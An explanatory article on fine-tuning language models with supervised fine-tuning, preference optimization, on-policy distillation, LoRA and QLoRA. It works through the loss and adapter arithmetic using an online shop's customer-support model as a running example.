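# Fine-tuning language models with LoRA, QLoRA and preference optimization, and evaluating them with LLM judges

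## What is fine-tuning, and when is it worth doing?

Fine-tuning means training an existing machine-learning model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples to make it better at a particular job. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the examples are usually texts of the kind the model should produce, such as a few hundred good answers to customers' questions. Training a large language model from scratch takes enormous amounts of text and computing power, but fine-tuning starts with a model that is already trained, so a small job can cost a few hundred dollars or less.

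Two popular techniques have made fine-tuning cheap. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, and QLoRA does the same on top of a compressed copy of the model. Developers often continue with preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of answers where somebody has marked one as better. To check whether the training helped, they commonly use another large language model (LLM) to grade the results, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. The grader makes mistakes, some of which favour models with a particular training history, so it makes sense to study training and grading together.

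### How a language model learns

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This is called next-token prediction. To write a reply, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete.

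A language model turns text into probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights (or parameters). Training adjusts them to reduce a measure of how wrong the model is, usually the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a training text reads "Your refund will arrive within five days", and the model, given the text up to "five", assigns "days" a probability of 0.25. The loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. It would be 0.69 if the probability were 0.5, 0 if it were 1, and 4.61 if it were 0.01. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens.

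Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers this average. For each weight *w*, the computer works out how much the loss *L* would change if the weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The factor η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training makes little progress if the learning rate is very low, but if it is very high, the steps overshoot and the model gets worse. The *LoRA Primer* from Thinking Machines Lab, a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, describes the learning rate as usually the most important setting in an experiment. Real training programs use refinements of this formula, but the principle is the same.

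Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text of every sort, which it learns to predict. This stage is called pretraining. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced a model pretrained on 45 trillion tokens. A model that has only been pretrained is good at continuing text, but it may not answer a question. Given "How do I return my shoes?", it may continue with three more questions, because web pages are full of lists of questions. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests paired with good responses, and often then on people's preferences, so it will normally answer. Either kind can serve as the base model, the one fine-tuning starts from, so it helps to know which kind was used for a given result.

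### From a downloaded model to a tested one

Suppose an online shop wants a model to draft replies to customers' messages, for its support staff to check and send. The shop picks an instruction-tuned, open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download) with 8 billion weights. Its staff collect past messages and the replies they would be happy to send again, and set aside a few hundred of these pairs for testing.

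The rest go into supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is gradient descent on the log loss again, now with the staff's replies as the text to predict. The shop would probably train a LoRA adapter, a set of much smaller matrices whose product is added to the 8 billion original weights, which stay frozen. Next, the tuned model writes two drafts for each of some new messages, and a member of staff marks the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model on these preference pairs, making the chosen drafts more probable relative to the rejected ones. OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for developers, lists chat messages with the right tone and style among the uses of DPO. That suits the shop, since its staff can tell a curt reply from a kind one more easily than they can write down a rule for the difference. Many projects stop after SFT.

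Finally, the original and tuned models both answer the messages that the staff set aside. Another language model, called the judge, is prompted to choose the better reply in each pair, and people judge a sample of the same pairs to see whether they agree with it. If the tuned model wins 60 of 100 comparisons, its win rate is 60%.

The shop should design the final comparison before it starts tuning. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* tells developers to invest in fine-tuning only after setting up evaluations, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the tuned model is better than the original. The guide also suggests a shortcut for getting training data, which is to write a good prompt for a large model, keep the outputs that pass the tests, and train a small model on them. This is cheap and effective, but it becomes awkward if the large model or a related one is later used as the judge.

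### Prompting, retrieval or fine-tuning?

Instead of fine-tuning, the shop could write a careful prompt with its rules and a few sample replies, and send it with every customer message. This is called prompting, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The shop could also add retrieval, where a program searches its documents for passages relevant to the message and pastes them into the prompt. This is widely known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

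Prompting should come first, if only because a person can try it in an afternoon. OpenAI's *Model optimization* says that prompting may be all a developer needs, and lists four benefits of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can use more examples than fit into a single request, and it can make prompts shorter. It can also train the model on private data without including that data as examples in every request. Finally, it can make a small, cheap model good at one task for which a large model would cost too much.

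How much these are worth depends mostly on volume. OpenAI reported that the job site Indeed cut the tokens in its prompts by 80% through fine-tuning. If the shop's prompt contained 2,000 tokens of rules and samples, the same cut would remove 1,600 tokens from each request, or 160 million a day at 100,000 messages. A shop with forty messages a day would save only 64,000 tokens a day and would still have to pay for the examples and the testing.

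Some measurements support fine-tuning a small model. *One Year of Tinker* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) reports an experiment by MIT researchers in which ordinary SFT raised a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model's accuracy at using software tools from 42.9% to 63.2%. Companies have also fine-tuned small models. According to Microsoft, CoStar, which runs the property site Homes.com, chose a fine-tuned version of Ministral-3B, a very small model, for its home search because the volume was high and replies had to be quick. *Advancing Fine-Tuning in Azure AI Foundry* (Frame, 2025) reports that Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, got better accuracy and much shorter waiting times by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Microsoft sells the service that both companies used, so these are a vendor's success stories, and neither account gives figures for both the tuned model and a well-prompted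 large one.

Fine-tuning on private data leaves traces of it in the model's weights, so people who can query the model may be able to extract some of that data, even if it is kept out of the prompt.

Fine-tuning is worst at teaching facts. In a 2023 passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Ted Sanders of OpenAI recommended against using it to teach a model knowledge. He considered it better suited to specialized tasks and styles, and "less reliable for factual recall", and compared putting text in the prompt to taking an exam with open notes. This is a practitioner's advice, not a controlled comparison, but the shop has a simpler reason to follow it because its returns policy may change. If the model retrieves the policy, somebody can update it by editing a document, whereas a policy stored in the weights requires retraining, which may not remove the old version. The sensible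 design for the support model therefore uses retrieval for policies and order details, and fine-tuning for the format and tone of replies.

If the shop is still undecided, it can run a small trial. OpenAI's guide to SFT recommends starting with 50 well-made examples. If those improve the results, more may help further. If they make no difference, the guide recommends rethinking the task or the prompt before collecting more.

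A fine-tuned model stays tied to its base model, and base models quickly become outdated. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (August 2024) described a version tuned by the company Cosine that had set a record of 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. General models have since far exceeded that score without any tuning by customers. A team that fine-tunes to gain raw ability can lose that advantage when the next model is released, whereas a house style or a low price per reply stays useful for longer.

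### Fine-tuning in 2026

OpenAI is phasing out the self-serve fine-tuning API it has offered since August 2023. According to its timetable, it closed the service on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On January 6, 2027 it will stop accepting new training jobs from everyone else. Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, and January 14, 2027 for those of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 just before training closes will therefore be able to use the model for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity.

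*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models" and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it was seeing fewer uses that require fine-tuning.

This explanation is believable, but it covers only part of what fine-tuning is for. Teams once fine-tuned largely to make a model stick to a format, and a good current model will do that on request. The explanation leaves out tuning a small model to replace a large one, which saves the customer money and reduces revenue for a company that sells the large one. Also, the models that OpenAI's guide lists for SFT all belong to the GPT-4.1 family of April 2025, so a customer in 2026 was comparing a tuned old model with an untuned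 new one. Falling demand under those conditions is weak evidence of how a tuned new model would have done.

Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools, sees the decision as a sign of a split in the industry. According to Sawers, Voss told developers that a few specialist firms are training models more than ever, while everyone else has shifted to working on the prompts, tools and tests around the model. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant Sawers also quotes, accepts that fine-tuning works but says it is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users.

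Managed fine-tuning services are also still available. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google still offered tuning for its Gemini models and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own platform, had earlier told customers that they could keep training GPT-4o there until at least the end of September 2026 and run the tuned models until March 2027.

The clearest growth is in open-weight models, which no provider can withdraw once people have downloaded them. Thinking Machines Lab launched its Tinker service in October 2025 with 14 of these models, and its *Tinker* announcement of December 12 ended the waiting list. Customers write their own training loop and keep control of their data, while Tinker supplies the hardware and trains LoRA adapters. One of its main functions computes the gradients and another updates the weights. By October 2026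 the company had added more than 20 models, and the range ran from 4 billion to a trillion parameters. The company also says that business customers have trained models that outperform leading general models on the customers' own tasks, though it has a commercial interest in that claim.

Cost is pushing companies the same way. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting. The same article notes that open models tuned on a company's data can match or beat closed ones on some tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open models only about four months behind the best closed ones. But AT&T is unusual in processing 45 billion tokens a day, and its 40% counts all work on open models, tuned or not. *Companies kick the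 tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found in August that open models were far from the norm in business, though several executives said they were experimenting with them.

Fine-tuning also takes less labour than it used to. In November 2026 Thinking Machines Lab had its new model, Inkling 2 Small, fine-tune the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B on its own. Inkling wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training recipes and corrected its own errors in 4 hours and 17 minutes, for $426, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026). The tuned model's prediction error on unseen data was about 15% lower than the base model's. A similar result would be encouraging for the shop, but a model can get better at predicting the staff's old replies without writing new ones that customers prefer.

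## What does supervised fine-tuning teach, and what data does it need?

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example consists of a prompt *x*, such as a customer's message, and a response *y* with tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T. The loss on one example is

*L*(θ) = −Σₜ log *p*_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here θ are the model's weights, and the sum is over the tokens of the response. Adding the logarithms of the token probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly this response.

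The model reads the prompt's tokens, but the sum leaves out how well it predicted them. Practitioners call this masking the prompt. Without masking, part of the training would teach the online shop's model to write customers' complaints.

Before training, a program also puts each exchange into a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn starts and ends. Suppose a customer wrote "My mug arrived broken." and the staff answered "Sorry! We will replace it." Here is the loss calculation for this exchange, with made-up probabilities.

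| Token | Counts? | Probability | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the customer's turn | no | | |
| The five tokens of the customer's message | no | | |
| Markers that close that turn and open the model's | no | | |
| Sorry | yes | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| ! | yes | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| We | yes | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| will | yes | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| replace | yes | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| it | yes | 0.80 | 0.22 |
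| . | yes | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Marker that ends the model's turn | yes | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The total is about 8.0, or 1.0 per token. The model would write this exact reply about once in 3,000 attempts, and training raises that probability. Researchers often report the exponential of the average loss, called perplexity, which is about 2.7 here. Low perplexity means the model assigns high probability to the text's tokens.

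The end-of-turn marker in the last row is easy to overlook. A chat program stops generating when the model produces this marker, so a model that never trains on it may keep generating text after it has answered. The template also has to be the same in training and in use.

Most examples are shorter than the sequence length used in training, so training programs often pack several into one sequence instead of padding each one. Ten 200-token exchanges fit into one 2,048-token sequence. The program should prevent the model from attending to one example while processing another, or the model will learn to answer one customer using another customer's messages as context.

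### Epochs and overfitting

One pass through the training examples is an epoch. The number of epochs varies widely. Olmo 3, an open model, was fine-tuned for two epochs on more than 2 million examples, while training on small, hand-picked datasets often takes 5 to 15. The usual worry about many epochs is overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it gets worse on other examples. The standard check is to hold some examples out of training and stop when the loss on them starts to rise.

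Stopping SFT when the held-out loss rises can end training far too early. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long written reasoning and found that held-out loss rose substantially while accuracy on science and maths tests kept improving. One plausible reason is that the loss penalizes a model for giving the example's wording a lower probability than its own, even if both are equally good.

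Real overfitting is visible in the model's responses. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, caused it by doubling the learning rate and training for 16 epochs without lowering it during training. Scores then fell on most tests, including the maths the model was training on, and responses grew longer again. Small models can overfit sooner. Kopiczko and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 29% after 8 epochs but 12% after 128, with the same number of weight updates in both runs. The shop should therefore save the model at several points during training, have each version answer the test messages, and choose the version with the best answers.

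### Style is easy to teach, knowledge is not

Two studies from May 2023 shaped how people think about SFT. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned it on just 1,000 examples. They took 750 from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wrote or edited the rest, keeping the prompts varied and the style of the answers uniform. Crowd workers compared the model's answers with those of commercial models on 300 new prompts. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%.

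The 43% includes ties, so GPT-4 won outright in the other 57%, but this is still a strong result for 1,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format to use with people. Their follow-up on conversation fits this conclusion. With no dialogues in its fine-tuning data, the model failed in 15 of 42 turns. After they added 30 dialogues, it failed in 1 of 46.

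The second study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), found the drawback. At the time, many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. The researchers trained such imitators from pretrained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' outputs with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best imitator's outputs as equal or better.

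Gudibande and colleagues then tested factual knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of short questions on which ChatGPT scored 31. They also trained separate models on 6,000 ChatGPT-written question-and-answer pairs that resembled the test.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Broad ChatGPT data | Pairs resembling the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on the broad data made the models worse at the test and improved none of the other benchmarks, but it did change the models' style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model also used a list 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The crowd workers had apparently rewarded confidence and good structure without noticing the errors, and GPT-4 showed the same pattern as a judge.

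Some of the drop may come from chatty answers scoring badly on a test that requires an exact short answer. The 6,000 pairs can't cover the facts in the test, so the gain in the last column probably comes from the models learning to give what they already knew in the right form, rather than from new knowledge.

Gudibande and colleagues also repeated other researchers' warning about teaching facts through SFT. If the example answers contain facts the base model doesn't know, the model practices stating things it has no basis for, which may teach it to guess. They didn't test this themselves, but it is another reason for the shop to keep its returns policy in a document.

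Their pessimism about problem solving has held up less well, because base models and training examples have improved. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 maths problems with long written reasoning from the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with the right answer. The 14B model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 14.7% to 66.0%, and its score on a programming test rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, although the training data was all maths. When the training data had the same problems and final solutions but no exploratory reasoning, the AIME score reached only 17.0%.

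The model may not have learned much of this from scratch. Training only on a toy arithmetic game, again with long reasoning, raised the AIME score to 41.7%, even though the game involves hardly any mathematics. The reasoning does show habits such as checking a result and backing out of a dead end, which a capable model can apply to what it already knows. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in the same family gained little or got worse after training on the maths data, and mostly learned to write at length. SFT can evidently bring out reasoning that a model is nearly capable of, but it helps much less when the model lacks the foundations.

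### How much data, and from whom?

The largest controlled study supports using small datasets. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 pretrained ones of roughly 7 billion parameters. On the three models where they compared dataset sizes, 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over 1,000. LIMA's carefully chosen examples also worked no better than samples of the same size from Alpaca and UltraChat, two sets of model-written answers.

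Long reasoning needs more training, though much of it can repeat the same examples. Using 51,200 weight updates in each case, Kopiczko and colleagues got 42% on AIME 2024 from 16 epochs on 3,200 examples, and 18% from one epoch on 51,200. Part of the gap arises because models trained for more epochs finish more of their answers, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. Across their tests, models finished 24% of their answers within the length limit after one epoch and 89% after 32. Ren and colleagues also found that repeating examples worked better than adding new ones at a fixed training budget, but new examples still helped somewhat. When they kept eight epochs and raised the number of examples from 2,500 to 20,000, with larger batches, the score on a graduate-level science test rose from 59.9% to 63.3%.

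What counts as good data is less obvious. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on solutions to the same maths problems, written either by people, who often skipped steps, or by Qwen3-32B, whose solutions were short. Training on the human solutions cut the model's programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%, while training on the Qwen3-32B solutions raised it slightly. The quality of the solutions may explain this, but so may familiarity, because text by a related model is more familiar to the model in training. Harada and colleagues found that a dataset's perplexity under the base model, which is lower for more familiar text, predicted the gains better than the dataset's similarity in topic to the test.

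Correct final answers in training data matter less than one would expect. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained only on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, the model did about as well as with correct reasoning, and sometimes better. They suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems, which may be more instructive. This gives the shop little reason to accept wrong answers in its own data, because its customers read the whole reply and a wrong refund amount does harm even when the steps before it are sensible.

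Developers now get much of their SFT data from stronger models, but the strongest model isn't always the best source. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths solutions from two models: the larger Qwen3-14B, and a version of Qwen2.5-7B already improved through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. The RL-improved model's solutions gave better results outside maths than the larger model's, and a mixture with 30% from the larger model did best.

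After training on the larger model's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 10%. It was probably answering in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, so part of the difference in their averages may be due to formatting. Using a weak model's solutions also has a disadvantage, which grows with the amount of data. Kopiczko and colleagues compared solutions from models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and measured the share of problems that the student solved in at least one of several attempts. With 6,400 updates, the best results were 54% with the smaller model's solutions and 55% with the larger model's. With 25,600 updates, they were 50% and 67%.

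The shop could test these results at little cost by training one adapter on the staff's old replies and another on replies that the base model drafted and the staff corrected, then comparing the two on the test messages. Drafts from a large commercial model are a third option, as long as an unrelated model judges the replies.

### Does SFT only memorize?

The title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) became a slogan among researchers that year. Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but the test prompts gave their values as 11, 12 and 13. Under the new rule, the success rate fell from 11.5% to 3.4% with more SFT but rose to 15.0% with RL. In a navigation task that switched from compass directions to left and right,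 accuracy fell from 80.8% to 1.3% with SFT but rose to 91.8% with RL. But the RL runs started from a model that had already been through some SFT, which they needed to get the output format right.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse and found that the models could still solve the task but were ignoring the new instruction. They used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and told the models to answer with the numbers 1 to 4. When they scored the answers as if the old words "up", "down", "left" and "right" were still correct, the models did almost as well as in the ordinary game. The models ignored the instruction because it had never changed in training and so had never mattered. When the researchers gave every training example its own random words for the four moves, the models learned to follow instructions they hadn't seen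 before.

The shop could easily make the same mistake by putting identical house rules in every training prompt. The model may then learn to ignore the rules, so editing them later may have no effect.

Other researchers blame the way the comparison was run. Ren and colleagues found that scores outside maths often dip early in training and recover later, so a short run can end while they are still low. Hou and colleagues pointed out that RL had trained on eight attempts per problem and SFT on one. When they gave SFT as many attempts, including wrong ones, it generalized about as well as RL, and with the best mixture of data it did better. However, 90% of the solutions in that mixture came from the model already trained with RL, so using it requires an RL run first. Together, the replies suggest that the slogan describes narrow data and short training more than SFT itself.

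### Training on the model's own responses

Another weakness of SFT on fixed responses is that the model learns to continue those responses, but in use it continues from its own text. An odd choice early on can therefore lead it into a situation that no training example covers. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes this as learning in contexts that are common for the teacher but not for the student.

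On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student, the model in training, write the response. At every position, a stronger teacher model computes its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

forward KL = Σ_v *p*_teacher(*v*) · log[*p*_teacher(*v*) / *p*_student(*v*)]

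reverse KL = Σ_v *p*_student(*v*) · log[*p*_student(*v*) / *p*_teacher(*v*)]

Both sums run over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Forward KL mainly penalizes the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, and reverse KL for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. SFT on a teacher's responses approximates minimizing forward KL. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that if we estimate the forward KL sum from one token sampled from the teacher, the only term that depends on the student is −log *p*_student of that token, which is the SFT loss.

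Developers of large models have adopted the method. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Qwen3's developers reported better results with it than with RL, in about a tenth of the computing time. But a customer deciding whether to go beyond SFT needs a comparison with training on fixed responses rather than with RL.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, made that comparison while holding the rest of the training constant. Across medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks, the best average accuracy was 72% with the student's responses and 73% with the teacher's. The direction of the KL mattered more. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and worked better on the student's responses. That may explain why *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), which used reverse KL to train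 a model on images and text, reports a gain of 1.2 points from student responses. Piskorz and colleagues did find that on-policy training helped with harder versions of the arithmetic task, but the advantage didn't reliably last through later RL.

On-policy distillation needs only the teacher's probability for each token the student generates, but a company that sells access to a closed model may not reveal even that. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, whereas an SFT team can remove bad responses before training. Ordinary SFT is therefore the sensible place for the shop to start.

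### What SFT cannot express

SFT cannot use a bad reply as an example of what to avoid. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The SFT loss pushes up the score of the example's token and pushes down all the others, each in proportion to its current probability. Suppose that for the first word of the reply about the broken mug, where the staff wrote "Sorry", the model gives "Apologies" a probability of 0.30 and "Calm", as in "Calm down", a probability of 0.01. Training then pushes "Apologies" down 30 times as hard as "Calm", even though "Apologies" would have been a good start.

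If one draft is polite and another is rude, the shop can use only the polite one as an SFT example. A preference pair includes both drafts and records which is better.

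## How do LoRA and QLoRA make fine-tuning cheaper?

Full fine-tuning of the shop's 8-billion-parameter model can take over 100 GB of memory, while a good consumer graphics card has 24 GB. The model's weights take up only a small part of that memory, and most of the rest holds numbers that the training program keeps for each weight it updates. LoRA saves most of the memory by freezing the model's weights and training only a small adapter. QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights, which take up most of the remaining memory.

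### The LoRA equation

Inside a language model, a list of a few thousand numbers, called a vector, represents each token. Most of the model's weights sit in large matrices, and each layer multiplies the vector *x* by several of them. Full fine-tuning changes such a matrix from *W* to *W* + Δ*W*, where Δ*W* has as many entries as *W*. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that a useful Δ*W* has a simple structure, and built it from two thin matrices:

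*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) · *BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is a small number such as 16, and the constant α controls the strength of the adapter's effect. Training changes *A* and *B* but not *W*.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with 8 billion parameters, has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, *A* and *B* have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 weights each, so LoRA trains 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many as the full matrix has. In general, the adapter has *r*(*d* + *k*) weights and the full matrix has *d* × *k*, so at a fixed rank this percentage shrinks as the matrix grows.

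The product *BA* has as many entries as *W*, so it can change all 16.8 million weights, but it can't change them independently. At rank 1, *BA* is one column times one row, so every row of Δ*W* is a multiple of the same row. Rank 16 allows a sum of 16 such matrices. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of 12,288. Fine-tuning on a large dataset can require a much higher rank.

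Before training, the program fills *A* with random numbers and *B* with zeros. *BA* is then zero, so *W*′ equals *W* and the model behaves exactly like the base model. If both matrices were random, *BA* would make the model worse before training began, and training would first have to undo that.

Filling both matrices with zeros would also reproduce the base model, but then nothing would train. The layer's output is *h* = *Wx* + (α/*r*)*BAx*. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to *h*, the gradients for the adapter are

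∂*L*/∂*B* = (α/*r*) · *g*(*Ax*)ᵀ

∂*L*/∂*A* = (α/*r*) · *B*ᵀ*g* *x*ᵀ

The gradient for each of the matrices *A* and *B* has the other as a factor, so if both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. If *A* starts with random values and *B* at zero, the first update changes *B*, and from then on *A* has a gradient too.

The factor 1/*r* keeps the early part of training from depending on the rank. *BA* is a sum of *r* products, each a column of *B* times a row of *A*, and dividing by *r* turns the sum into an average. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* shows that the expected first update to the model is then the same at every rank.

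### Less memory and less arithmetic

Gradient descent needs a gradient for every weight it updates. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, a refinement of gradient descent that also keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and its square to set the step size. Programs often store each average in 32 bits, along with a 32-bit copy of the weight, because a 16-bit number can be too coarse to record a tiny update. A trained weight can therefore take up 16 bytes, compared with 2 for a frozen one.

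LoRA needs none of these extra numbers for the frozen weights. When Hu and colleagues used it to adapt GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, memory use fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The frozen model took up almost all of the remaining memory, since 175 billion weights at 2 bytes each come to 350 GB.

The saving in arithmetic is smaller. Thinking Machines Lab counts the multiply-adds for one token and a square matrix with *N* rows and *N* columns. A bar marks the gradient of the loss with respect to a quantity, and in full fine-tuning each of these steps takes *N*² multiply-adds:

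1. Compute the output: *y* = *Wx*.
2. Pass the gradient back to the layer's input: *x̄* = *W*ᵀ*ȳ*.
3. Compute the gradient for the weights: *W̄* = *ȳx*ᵀ.

That makes 3*N*² in total. LoRA doesn't update *W*, so it skips step 3 for that matrix. It still needs step 2, because the adapters in earlier layers depend on that gradient. *A* and *B* have *NR* weights each, where *R* is the rank, and go through all three steps, which adds 6*NR*. The ratio of LoRA to full fine-tuning is therefore

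(2*N*² + 6*NR*) / 3*N*² = 2/3 + 2*R*/*N*

With *N* = 4,096 and rank *R* = 16, LoRA requires 67.4% as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning, and at rank 256 it requires 79%. These figures leave out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which require the same arithmetic under both methods and make up a larger share of the total for long texts.

In practice, LoRA can cut the time per token by a bit less than the formula's prediction of about a third. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 at 32.5 tokens per second on each GPU (the type of chip that does the training) with full fine-tuning and 43.1 with LoRA, which is about a quarter less time per token.

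### Merging an adapter, or serving many

After training, a developer can add (α/*r*)*BA* to *W* once and save the result. The merged model has the same size and speed as the base model, and subtracting (α/*r*)*BA* restores the old weights. The developer can instead keep the adapter separate and add its output to the frozen matrix's output for every token.

Keeping many versions of a model takes much less storage when each version is a separate adapter. Thinking Machines Lab counts 0.70 billion adapter weights for Llama-3.1-8B at rank 256, which is equivalent to about 44 million at rank 16. In 16 bits, the rank-16 adapter takes up 88 MB, compared with 16 GB for the model. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 versions of GPT-3 would take up 354 GB as one model plus 100 adapters, and 35 TB as full copies.

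A server can also handle requests for different adapters in the same batch. It multiplies all the requests' vectors by the shared *W* together, then adds the output of the right adapter to each result. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang support this, so the shop could run one adapter for customers' returns and another for wholesale orders on the same GPU. With merged weights, it would need a full copy of the model for each task.

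How much a separate adapter slows a model depends on the system. In a single run, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-QLoRA*, measured a delay of 5.6% in reading the prompt and 24% in generating the reply. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) reports no measurable delay in generation from a 42 MB adapter, but its model was reading weights from a solid-state drive, which probably hid the adapter's delay.

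### How QLoRA stores the frozen model in 4 bits

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can train LoRA adapters on a model whose frozen weights are stored in 4 bits instead of 16. A 4-bit code can distinguish only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit code, but it suits frozen weights well because training never has to make small changes to them. The method let the researchers fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB GPU. They estimated that ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning would need more than 780 GB of memory.

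The program first divides each matrix into blocks of 64 weights. In each block it finds the largest absolute value, *c*, and divides all 64 weights by it, so that they lie between −1 and 1. It then replaces each result with the nearest of these 16 levels, here rounded to three decimals:

−1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723, 1

The program stores only the 4-bit number of each weight's level and a single *c* for the whole block. To dequantize a weight, or recover it, the program multiplies its level by *c*. Suppose *c* is 0.08 and a weight is 0.03. Dividing the weight by *c* gives 0.375, the nearest level is 0.338, and the recovered weight is 0.338 × 0.08 = 0.027.

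Small blocks limit the damage from outliers. If the same block contained a weight of 0.8, then *c* would be 0.8 and our weight would become 0.0375 after division. It would then be rounded to 0, the nearest level.

Dettmers and colleagues call these levels 4-bit NormalFloat, or NF4. They are about 0.08 apart near zero and 0.3 apart at the ends. This spacing suits trained weights, most of which follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. With evenly spaced levels, a few levels near zero would have to represent most of the weights, while the outer ones would hardly ever be used.

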